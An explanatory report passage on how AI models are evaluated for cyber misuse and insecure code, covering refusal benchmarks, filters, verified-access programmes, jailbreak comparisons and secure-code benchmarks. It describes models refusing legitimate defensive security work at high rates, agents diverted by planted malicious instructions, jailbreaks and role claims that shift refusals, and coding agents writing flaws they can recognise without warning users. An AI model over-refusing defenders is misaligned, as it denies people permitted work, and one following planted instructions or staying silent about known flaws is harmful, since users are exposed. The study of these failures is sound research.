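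An overall score can hide a model's failure to refuse cyberattack requests. On SORRY-Bench, a model that helped with all ten system-intrusion requests and refused everything else would have complied with 10 of 440 requests, or 2.3%. That is lower than the 5.2% for Claude 2.1, one of the strictest models that Xie and colleagues tested.

A real model's overall score can hide how often it helps with cybercrime. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports HarmBench results for Mistral Large in several set-ups. Overall compliance was 35.0% in the ordinary helpful set-up and 20.7% in one of the others. Compliance with requests about chemical and biological weapons fell from 26.8% to 3.6%, but for cybercrime it fell only from 43.3% to 35.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. Anyone who saw only the overall score would think the model had become much safer, and would have little reason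 to suspect that it still helped with more than a third of the cybercrime requests.

Models may refuse requests for help with cyberattacks less often than other harmful requests, because requests about cyberattacks are usually full of technical terms. When Xie and colleagues reworded their requests with technical terms, all eight models they tried complied more often, by 8 to 19 percentage points.

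A good score in the cyber category wouldn't be enough to show that a model is safe in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR-Bench for testing only single messages and for not explaining how its results relate to risk once people are using the model. Most of these tests leave out follow-up questions, which an attacker could ask.

### Knowledge questions

WMDP (2024), a benchmark by Li, Pan and colleagues, measures what a model knows rather than what it will do. Its cyber section has nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that would help an attacker. Each question has four answers to choose from, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to test methods of removing dangerous knowledge from models.

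A high WMDP score is therefore no evidence that a model would help an attacker. Testing knowledge is still useful because refusals can fail. A jailbreak can only extract knowledge that the model already has. If a model did no better than chance on good questions, that would be reassuring even if its refusals could be bypassed.

A high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Choosing the right answer from four is easier than producing it, and producing it is easier than carrying out the attack. Bhatt and colleagues say that such questions measure how well a model retrieves information, while CyberSecEval tests what it does. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, likewise call WMDP mainly a proxy for the risk from knowledge. A model with a very low score would probably also be a poor assistant for defenders.

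Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, take this objection further. They argue that even a good test of ability is weak evidence of risk without evidence on whether attackers would adopt the model and how much damage they could then do. In their case study, leading models complied with most requests for cyber assistance but were only moderately accurate, and they judged the risk to be moderate. That verdict is out of date because models have become far more accurate since February 2025. But their argument doesn't depend on the verdict, and it applies to refusal tests as much as to WMDP.

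### False refusals

Xie and colleagues admit that a model that refuses everything would get the best possible score on SORRY-Bench. Researchers usually check for excessive refusal by measuring the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses.

CyberSecEval 2, by Bhatt and colleagues, also measures how often models refuse harmless requests that sound as though they might be harmful. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these requests, but CodeLlama 70B refused 70%. It had done about as well as other leading models at refusing to help with attacks, and that test alone would not have revealed how often it refused harmless requests.

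Adding a filter also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. Wan and colleagues combined two Llama 3 models with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that checks for harmful content. When Llama Guard 3 checked both the requests and the answers, it roughly halved the number of attack requests that got help, but the false refusal rate rose from almost nothing to 10%. When it checked only the answers, that rate was 2%.

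A few percentage points can matter a lot. For example, suppose two models each get 10,000 security requests, 200 from attackers and 9,800 from defenders.

| | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests refused | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Attackers' requests answered | 80 | 20 |
| Defenders' requests refused | 196 of 9,800 (2%) | 1,176 of 9,800 (12%) |

The strict model refuses 60 more requests from attackers and 980 more from defenders, or about 16 defenders' requests for each extra attacker's request. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the requests were for. Refusing 16 requests from defenders is probably worthwhile if it stops an attack on a hospital, but not if the attacker will soon get the same answer from another model.

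A model that could tell harmless requests from dangerous ones wouldn't face this trade-off. CyberDualEval measures how close current models come. For each of 430 vulnerable programs, Saebo and colleagues asked models, in separate requests, to find and explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write an exploit (a working attack). Three security experts rated how far each proof of concept would take someone towards an attack. Requests for the 430 explanations and the 157 least dangerous proofs of concept count as safe, and the other 703 requests count as risky.

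Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra refused the smallest share of safe requests among these five, with refusals for only five of the explanations but all 157 of the safe proofs of concept. The three open models (GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests, and succeeded at about 60% of the risky requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check.

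Answering every request for an explanation and refusing everything else would have beaten all ten models on the main score, which rewards answering safe requests and refusing risky ones. This crude rule ignores the differences between proofs of concept, and the models were hardly better at noticing them. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the safer ones more often (93.0%) than the more dangerous ones (75.8%). Experts also find this hard: when two of them rated the same proof of concept, they agreed on whether it was one of the safer or more dangerous ones 82.4% of the time.

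Saebo and colleagues added a sentence to requests claiming that the user was a student, a company's security engineer, a penetration tester or someone running a benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra then refused fewer of the risky requests, but Opus 5.5 answered fewer of the safe ones, so an honest tester who explains the job to Opus 5.5 might get less help than one who doesn't.

For the closed models, 99.5% of these refusals came from the provider's filter stopping the request or the service switching to a different model, not from the model itself. CyberDualEval therefore largely tests companies' filters, which the companies can loosen for some customers.

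### Filters and verified access

Anthropic's filters are classifiers, programs that sort requests into types before the model can respond. Anthropic has described two types that they block. Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no legitimate purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, can also help defenders, and approved users can get access to them.

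Security professionals who pay for Claude can apply for approval through the Cyber Verification Program. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers. According to Anthropic, people without approval can still use the general models to review code, look for flaws in their own software and sort security alerts, but the classifiers may interrupt them if they analyse malware or check whether an exploit works. Fintable (2026) published a letter in which Anthropic's safeguards team says that ransomware development stays blocked even for verified users.

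OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defenders. In April the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses legitimate security work less often and can help analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced the model's successor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, in May.

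Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Verification is a sensible response to dual use, but it works only as well as the identity checks, and a criminal who takes over an approved account also gets its access.

Defenders have complained about the filters all year. In early April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun to block vulnerability research that it had allowed a few days before. When a writer at AppSec Santa (2026) was studying a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that targeted Claude Code, Claude Code refused to discuss it. The most serious complaint came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, and Saebo and colleagues report that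 leading models then refused to help with critical parts of the defence. Hugging Face switched to open models that it ran itself.

These are individual stories, and people don't write articles when a model grants their request. But the stories fit the false refusal rates in CyberDualEval, which come from a systematic test.

Anthropic acknowledges that its filters block harmless requests and says this is deliberate. The filters let through only requests that look very clearly safe, and the company made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It expects more false alarms as a result, but also more confidence that the filter will catch dangerous requests. It also offers a form for contesting mistaken blocks. OpenAI responded, according to Axios, that it wants its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", with identity checks and monitoring to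 make this possible.

Verification resolves the complaint only for people who can wait for approval. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton describes getting approved a few days after applying. That is soon enough for a planned penetration test but much too slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder, so companies that expect to need this help should probably apply before anything goes wrong. Helton also doubts that the remaining controls are strict enough to stop someone determined to write ransomware.

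### American and Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has compared how American and Chinese models respond to malicious requests. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

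A gap of 86 points is too large to dismiss, but the models weren't all tested in quite the same way. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models on its own computers instead of using the companies' services. That can be true only of models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's and OpenAI's gpt-oss. GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were also tested, are available only through services that may add their own filters, and those filters could explain part of the gap. The 94% also applies to only one jailbreak, and developers can train their models to resist a well-known one.

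The government that made the comparison wasn't neutral about the result. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, as saying "American AI dominates". This is a reason for someone else to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Later results vary more. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published by NIST, found that the model would help agents develop exploits but seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other open Chinese models. CAISI assessed Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting. The three open models in CyberDualEval, all Chinese, behaved much like Kimi K3. A university team and a security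 company ran those tests, and neither took part in either government's work.

The comparisons also come out irregularly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government kept the results internal for months. By the time results come out, attackers may have moved on to a newer model.

Refusal rates also mean less for open models than for closed ones. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, NIST notes that people who run an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. If GLM-5.2 had refused every malicious request in CAISI's tests, that would have helped prevent misuse through a hosted service but done little to stop a gang with its own copy.

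## Security flaws in code written for ordinary requests

The measured rate of flaws in code like the shopkeeper's login page depends heavily on how researchers check the code and which tasks they choose. Researchers also seldom have human programmers do the same tasks, so even a high flaw rate may not mean that a model writes less secure code than a person would.

### Two ways to grade code

Static analysis checks a program's text without running it. A scanner searches for a list of suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code, and reports every match. This takes little enough computing to use on thousands of files, and it works even on fragments that wouldn't run.

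The first CyberSecEval, from 2023, tested for insecure code using static analysis. Bhatt and colleagues ran 189 rules, covering 50 types of flaw, over open-source programs. Wherever a rule matched, they asked the model to write the code at that spot, either by continuing from the preceding lines or by following a description. They then ran the same rules on the model's answers and found a match in about 30% of them. When they checked a sample by hand, 96% of the flagged answers were insecure, and the rules had caught 79% of the insecure ones. The true share of insecure answers was therefore probably nearer 36%.

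Hariharan and colleagues objected in *Rethinking CyberSecEval* (2024) that this test's rules take little account of context and that some prompts practically require the code that the rules forbid. For example, an outdated hash function (a way of turning data into a short fingerprint) is dangerous in a program that stores passwords and harmless in one that looks for duplicate photos, but a simple rule flags both. If the prompt names the function, a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions, so its score partly measures how closely it follows them.

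When an exploit-based test succeeds against the running program, the flaw is real, and nobody has to judge from context whether it matters. But the test covers only the attacks someone thought to write, so a program that passes may still have other flaws. For example, an attack on the shop's login form could easily miss the password written into the page's code, which a scanner would find immediately.

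Researchers need both security tests and functional tests, which check that the program does its job, because a program that does nothing will pass every security test.

A security test that appears to run an exploit may not actually run one. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, report that many security tests in an existing collection only searched the program's text, so a model could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. They rewrote the tests and tried them on a decoy, a vulnerable program with every line of the correct fix pasted in as a comment. The decoy behaves exactly like the original vulnerable program, so a test that passes it is checking the text. They discarded any task whose test passed the decoy.

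### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues released their benchmark in October 2026. It starts from 150 real flaws. Of these, 115 have public CVE records, and the other 35 come from Java applications that security experts built around flaws in their companies' own software. Each flaw comes with a project that contains it, a known fix, functional tests, and security tests that attack the running program.

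Wu and colleagues then removed the code where each flaw had been and asked an agent to write it again. They removed only the affected functions in the smallest task (155 lines on average), whole files in the middle one (1,782 lines), and a big part of the project or all of it in the largest (4,120 lines). With three tasks for each of the 150 flaws, there are 450 in total.

The agent gets a specification that describes what the missing code should do without mentioning security. Alibaba's language model Qwen3.8-Max drafted these specifications without seeing the fix. A second agent that could see the fix, and then five security experts, removed anything that revealed the fix or pushed the reader towards the flawed version. As a last check, the known fix had to pass both sets of tests on every task, and an agent that did nothing had to fail both.

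Each agent then tries every task once, without internet access and without seeing the tests. This gives three rates, all of them shares of the 450 tasks:

- The functional pass rate is the share in which the code passes the functional tests.
- The security pass rate is the share in which it passes the security tests.
- The joint pass rate is the share in which it passes both.

The six agents had functional pass rates of 73.6% to 91.3%, but their joint pass rates were only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best joint rate. Of its 450 results, 113 passed both sets of tests, 297 worked but were vulnerable, 39 failed both, and one passed only the security tests. Its rates are therefore

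functional: (113 + 297) / 450 = 91.1%

security: (113 + 1) / 450 = 25.3%

joint: 113 / 450 = 25.1%.

The share of its working code that was vulnerable is

297 / (113 + 297) = 72.4%.

Nearly three quarters of Fable 5's working code contained a known flaw. Success on one version of a task also did not reliably predict success on the others. Fable 5 wrote working, secure code at all three sizes for only 12% of the flaws.

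In one task, the agent had to rewrite the part of a Java program that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, and it found and fixed a problem that would have let a corrupt archive through without an error. But its code read the uploaded files with a library's default settings, which let a malicious file run code on the server. None of its own checks had used a malicious file. The code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the library's safe settings and passed every test.

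The joint rate varied widely by type of flaw. Across the six agents, it was 34.3% for memory-safety flaws, where a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, 2.4% for flaws that let an attacker make the server fetch things it shouldn't, and 0.7% for flaws that reveal private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers routinely check the limits of a list, while deciding which data to withhold requires thinking about who will use the program. This seems right, and it fits Kimi K3's checks.

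It also raises a question of fairness. In one task, the agent had to write a function that reads whatever file an address points to. The secure version refuses files outside a certain folder, but the specification doesn't require this, and all six agents left it out. The omission is still a real flaw that an attacker could exploit. But a programmer might have left the check out too, and Wu and colleagues didn't give the tasks to programmers, so the near-zero scores could reflect a weakness of models or the difficulty of guessing an unstated rule.

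Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of Fable 5's attempts at the test, which may have lowered its score slightly. One of Alibaba's Qwen models may have had a slight advantage, because it wrote much of the test material and several of the researchers work on Qwen models. It came third, so there is no obvious sign that this helped.

### How far this applies to everyday code

Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard and security-critical tasks, so the 72.4% is not the chance that an ordinary piece of Fable 5's code has a flaw. For the flaws with CVE records, they kept only types on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. They then scored each candidate's difficulty by the number of files and lines the fix changed and the size of the project, and took the hardest ones in each language. From those that passed the checks, the experts favoured the most severe types.

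Most programming isn't like this. Suppose that 5% of everyday tasks are as risky as those in the benchmark, and that the working code for the other 95% has a flaw 1% of the time. The overall flaw rate is then

0.05 × 72.4% + 0.95 × 1% = 4.6%.

The 5% and the 1% are invented, but they show how far the everyday rate could be from the benchmark's. Even a low rate per task can be serious. If an application consists of 50 such pieces of code, and flaws in them are independent, the chance that at least one piece has a flaw is about 90%.

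Wu and colleagues built the benchmark from code that people had written, all of which contained the flaw, so the original programmers would have a joint rate of zero. This is the benchmark's only human result, and it doesn't show that Fable 5 is the better programmer, because almost anyone else would score higher on a set made up only of tasks that the original programmers got wrong.

Other benchmarks have found very different rates of security flaws. In BaxBench, from 2025, models write the server side of a web application from scratch. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, and security experts wrote the attacks used to test the code. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of the applications working. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working applications.

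In *SoK*, a review of secure code generation published in June, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on BaxBench and on CWEval, a set of 119 much shorter tasks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 requests to add features to real Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program to an agent and accepting the result with little review.) As in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, a person first wrote each feature insecurely and somebody later fixed it. The table shows the agent with the best joint rate in each test, except for SusVibes, where it shows the one with the best functional rate.

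| Benchmark | Agent | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Share of working code that was vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 96.6% | 91.6% | 5% |
| BaxBench | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 58.2% | 41.8% | 28% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini is an older and smaller model than Fable 5, yet its working code was vulnerable far less often. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. The two benchmarks at the bottom consist entirely of places where a programmer had already made a mistake, while BaxBench and CWEval do not. The same agent also did much worse on BaxBench's whole applications than on CWEval's short exercises. A single figure for how much AI-written code is insecure therefore depends mostly on the tasks chosen.

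The SusVibes flaws can be subtle. In one task, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a function that checks a user's password. The function worked, but it returned an answer immediately in certain cases, so an attacker who measured the delay could work out which usernames exist. Better programming ability didn't fully solve such problems. In one set-up, Gemini 3 Pro completed twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that both completed, its code was secure only about 1.3 times as often. In the other two set-ups, its code was less secure than the older model's.

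*SecureVibeBench* (2025) uses 105 tasks to test for memory-safety flaws in C and C++. It also found that agents struggled to write code that was both correct and secure. To grade the new code, it runs the historical attack, then uses a scanner to look for flaws the attack would miss.

### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues tested whether asking for secure code would help. They reran four of the six agents with one sentence added to every task, asking the agent to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

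| Agent | Joint pass rate without the reminder | Joint pass rate with it | Vulnerable share of working code without it | Vulnerable share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 72% | 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 76% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 75% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 76% | 73% |

For three of the four agents, the one-sentence reminder improved security a lot and hardly changed functional pass rates. These agents were evidently already able to write many of the secure versions. Still, about half or more of their working code remained vulnerable. The reminder also did little to stop code from exposing private information or servers from fetching the wrong things, so a general request for security doesn't seem to make agents consider which data to withhold.

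The SusVibes results are less encouraging. Its agents had a general security reminder from the start, so the 11.8% in the earlier table already includes its effect. Zhao and colleagues then tried stronger help with Claude 4 Sonnet. When they told it exactly which type of flaw to avoid, its joint rate rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they had it first choose the likely types from a list, the joint rate rose to 14.5%, but the functional rate fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent chose about seven types per task, although usually only one was relevant, and it often still missed that one.

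The two studies' results probably differ in part because they tested different models. Claude 4 Sonnet came out in May 2025, and the agents that responded well to the reminder are all from 2026. Results on BaxBench fall in between, with Patir and colleagues finding that a security prompt raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's joint rate from 34.2% to 38.3%. Asking for security takes little effort and is usually worth it, but the shop owner would have to know to ask.

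### Flaws copied from existing code

Agents usually work inside an existing project and read its code to learn its conventions. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also copy its security flaws. They gave agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure.

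Sun and colleagues removed security-critical code from five real C and C++ projects and made 20 pairs of tasks, which differed only in whether similar existing code was secure or insecure. All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. Since nothing else differed within a pair, the existing code must have caused the drop. The sample is small, though, and the researchers picked places where similar code existed, so the effect in ordinary work may well be smaller.

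In the other experiment, agents wrote a new web application alongside finished ones that they did not need to read. Insecure finished applications lowered the joint rate by 3.4 points on average compared with having none, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Applications with unrelated types of flaw made little difference, which suggests that agents copy particular solutions rather than becoming careless in general.

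Telling models to follow the project's existing style, as programmers often do for good reason, made them more likely to copy its security flaws. Warnings about existing bugs and reminders about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it. With a security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure C and C++ code every time when the similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it wasn't.

The Last Secure Code Benchmark gives some evidence of the same habit. In five of the six agents, the share of working results that were secure was higher for the largest tasks than for the smallest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 21% for the smallest and 36% for the largest. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was about the same for both. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce what was there, while one building all of the code chooses its own design. Their experts also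 examined failed attempts and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw.

People copy code from their coworkers too, and Sun and colleagues didn't test how often programmers make the same mistake. But agents can add code much faster than people can review it. A flaw that one agent copies can become an example for the next, so a project's security could get steadily worse. This long-term decline is a reasonable worry, but Sun and colleagues didn't show that it happens, because they studied only one step of the process.

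### Knowing a rule and applying it

A model might write insecure code because it hasn't learned secure practices, or because it has learned them but doesn't apply them. To separate these explanations, Patir and colleagues turned 456 published rules for secure programming into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions cover each rule's content, why it matters, how to follow it and when it applies. The four models they tested averaged between 86% and 97%, depending on the set of rules. They did worst on questions about why breaking a rule in C or C++ causes problems.

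The same models did much worse when they had to write code. Patir and colleagues subtracted the joint pass rate from the knowledge score and found an average gap of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the joint rate also falls when a program doesn't work. Only 12.8% of Qwen2.5-14B's BaxBench applications worked, so its joint rate couldn't have been higher than that, however well it applied the rules. Answering a question about a rule is also easier than writing a program that follows it.

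A fairer comparison includes only code that works. About 71% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working programs on CWEval were secure, and 65% on BaxBench. Both rates are still well below its knowledge scores, though the gap is smaller.

Sometimes a model didn't apply the rule at all, for instance by putting a visitor's text into a web page without making it safe. In other cases it applied the rule incorrectly. One model had to validate some text before adding it to a web server's reply. Its check missed the purpose of the validation, which was to block dangerous line breaks, and instead tested whether the text used a valid character encoding, a test that line breaks pass.

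Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that models can write security flaws they are able to identify. After agents had written vulnerable C and C++ code, the researchers asked them whether it contained any bugs, and the agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time. They seldom mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

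The agents were asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases they said they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Explanations after the fact can be wrong, but this one agrees with the experiment. The review result is a bit less certain because the agents reviewed only flawed code, so we don't know whether they would have left secure code alone when asked the same question.

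### Remedies

Training models more on security rules has had mixed results, although it should help if the main problem were a lack of knowledge. Patir and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with two versions that other researchers had trained for security. One more than doubled the joint rate on BaxBench, from 3.8% to 8.4%, but did slightly worse than the original on CWEval. The other improved only a little on BaxBench and did much worse on CWEval.

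Having a model criticise and rewrite its own code can make the code more secure but also stop it working. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did this on CWEval, the share of its working programs that were secure rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the share of all its programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. As a result, slightly fewer programs were both functional and secure. In one task, the model replaced the requested type of encryption with a more modern one, so the program that had to decrypt the result no longer could.

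The biggest gain came from letting the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, open files and run commands as an agent. Its joint rate rose from 60.5% to 91.6% on CWEval and from 34.2% to 41.8% on BaxBench. Patir and colleagues recommend also letting agents run security tests while they work, so that agents get immediate feedback when an attack succeeds or a repair breaks something. They also want training and prompts to specify the exact fix and where to apply it, instead of repeating general rules.

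Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tried a version of this with four Claude models and 26 short Python tasks. One model reviewed the code, and the model that had written it then made repairs. This cut scanner alerts by 42% on average, or by 57% when the model making the repairs was also given the scanners' alerts. However, 15% to 22% of the repairs added a new type of alert.

The 57% figure is less impressive than it looks because the same scanners supplied the hints and graded the result. The pipeline also checked only that the repaired code was valid Python, so a repair that removed a dangerous feature would have counted as a success. The lack of functional tests is a serious omission given what happened when models rewrote their code on CWEval.

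Another option is to have a model review new code separately before it goes into a project. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes to programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes had introduced a flaw, and the models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different problem in the right file.

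These projects had accepted all of the changes, so any review they did at the time failed to stop the flaws. As with the coding benchmarks, people therefore score zero by construction, and the comparison isn't fair. But the result does show that a model can catch mistakes that a project's own checks missed. Agents also reviewed their own code well in the study by Sun and colleagues, so a review step is one of the more promising remedies.

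### Harmful code from innocent requests

The accidental flaws described so far do harm only if an attacker finds and uses them, but an innocent request can also produce code that is harmful in itself. Scam2Prompt, one of the sources of Young and Moody's prompt bank, tests for this. It starts with known scam websites, identifies what each pretended to offer, and uses a language model to write ordinary programming requests on the same subject, such as a request for a script that looks up cryptocurrency prices. In response, some models wrote code that connected to a scam site, presumably because they had learned its address from their training text.

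In the first round, four models produced malicious code in 4.24% of cases. The researchers then tested seven newer models on the 1,559 prompts that had produced malicious code from all four, and the newer models did so at rates from 12.7% to 43.8%.

The higher figures, which people tend to quote, apply only to prompts on which four models had already made the mistake. The 4.24% is closer to an ordinary rate, though it also comes from requests on subjects where scams are common. The results are still concerning because the newer models repeated the mistake so often, and users have no reason to check the address if the program works. A programmer who searches the web for the same service could also land on a scam site, but nobody measured how often that happens, so it's unclear whether the model adds to the risk.

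In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt contained words politically sensitive in China. Without such words, 19% of its answers had severe vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%.

CrowdStrike used the right baseline, the same model with a neutral prompt, so the rise of about eight points is decent evidence that the wording mattered. It doesn't show that anyone intended the effect. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to react badly to these words in general, which is plausible but unproven. The test used a model from January 2025, so the result may not hold for DeepSeek's current models.

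### Code in real projects

Laboratory tasks can't show how much insecure code people keep. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in February 2024 for comments in which programmers credited an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". After removing duplicates, documents and files in languages they couldn't check well, they had 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The credit was actually in a comment in 7,117 of these.

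A scanner found at least one Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) match in 861 files, or 12.1%. The rate was highest in Python, at roughly 16% to 18% for the two main tools, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Some matches were passwords written into the code, which was among the five most severe types of flaw.

This is far below the 72% and 79% from the laboratory, even though the models were much older. The two kinds of figure measure different things, because most files on GitHub do nothing especially risky and programmers may have fixed some flaws before sharing their code. The scanner also finds only the patterns it knows, so the 87.9% of files without a match are not necessarily secure.

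The 12.1% figure could also be too high. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything below the comment as AI-written, but a programmer might have credited ChatGPT for one function and written the rest of the file alone. In half of the flagged files, the first flaw was more than 43 lines below the comment. A match may also be harmless in context, as the critics of CyberSecEval pointed out. Students and beginners may be more likely than professionals to credit an AI tool in a comment.

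The study's comparison of Python code from Copilot and ChatGPT is doubtful. Schreiber and Tippe conclude that Copilot's code was more secure, with one flaw per 1,739 lines against one per 399 for ChatGPT. But their own totals work out to one flaw per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the order. They may have calculated the average in some other way, but the comparison is too doubtful to be a basis for choosing a tool.

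The most important gap is again the lack of a human baseline. Schreiber and Tippe didn't scan similar files that people had written without AI, so 12.1% might be better or worse than the human rate. They mention two experiments with programmers that reached opposite conclusions about whether an assistant makes code less secure, and suggest a direct comparison as future work. It would be fairly easy to run the same scanner on files of the same length and language from before 2021, when AI coding tools were rare.

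CVE records would be better evidence of harm than scanner matches, but they are difficult to trace to AI-written code. Yang and colleagues had to find the change that introduced each of their 265 flaws. They note that public notices usually identify only the fix, and that automatic tracing is unreliable. Even when the change is found, it can be unclear whether a person or a model wrote it, because many programmers don't record that they used a model. A count of CVEs from AI-written code would therefore probably be too low.

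Even an accurate count of the flaws models introduce would not show whether they make more mistakes than programmers unless we also knew how much code they write. Sun and colleagues cite a statement by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. If models and programmers at such a company made mistakes at the same rate, about three quarters of new flaws would come from AI. Only a share clearly above 75% would suggest that models make mistakes more often.

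## Tests of whether models can find flaws and carry out attacks

Language models are getting better at finding flaws in software and building attacks that exploit them. Researchers measure this ability with tests that range from small security puzzles to an attack on a simulation of a company's entire network.

### Why refusals get in the way

Refusals make a model look less capable than it is, because tests of ability score a refusal the same as a failed attempt. People may still be able to use the ability through a jailbreak, approved access or a private copy of an open model, so researchers often test models with the provider's filters switched off.

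Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, did this when they asked agents to turn known flaws into working attacks. Without filters, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times. With the standard filters back on, it never succeeded, and in 88.2% of cases the filter stopped the agent before it had used a single tool. The 120 describes what the model can do, and the zero describes what an ordinary customer gets by asking plainly. (The researchers didn't try to word their requests to get past the filters, so the zero isn't evidence about a more determined customer.)

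Switching off the filters doesn't remove the refusals that a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the 898 tasks, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 refused 23, so their scores may be slightly too low.

### Puzzles and known flaws

The easiest tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, which security professionals also use for practice. The player breaks into a program built for the purpose and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. Researchers often use two collections, NYU CTF, which has 200 puzzles, and Cybench, which has 40. The puzzles are easy to score, but the programs are small and the flaws are artificial.

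*CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers run this input on the program before and after the repair. If it triggers the flaw only in the older version, the agent has reproduced the right flaw, so nobody needs to judge the answer by hand. In a separate, open-ended search, they also found and disclosed 34 previously unknown flaws.

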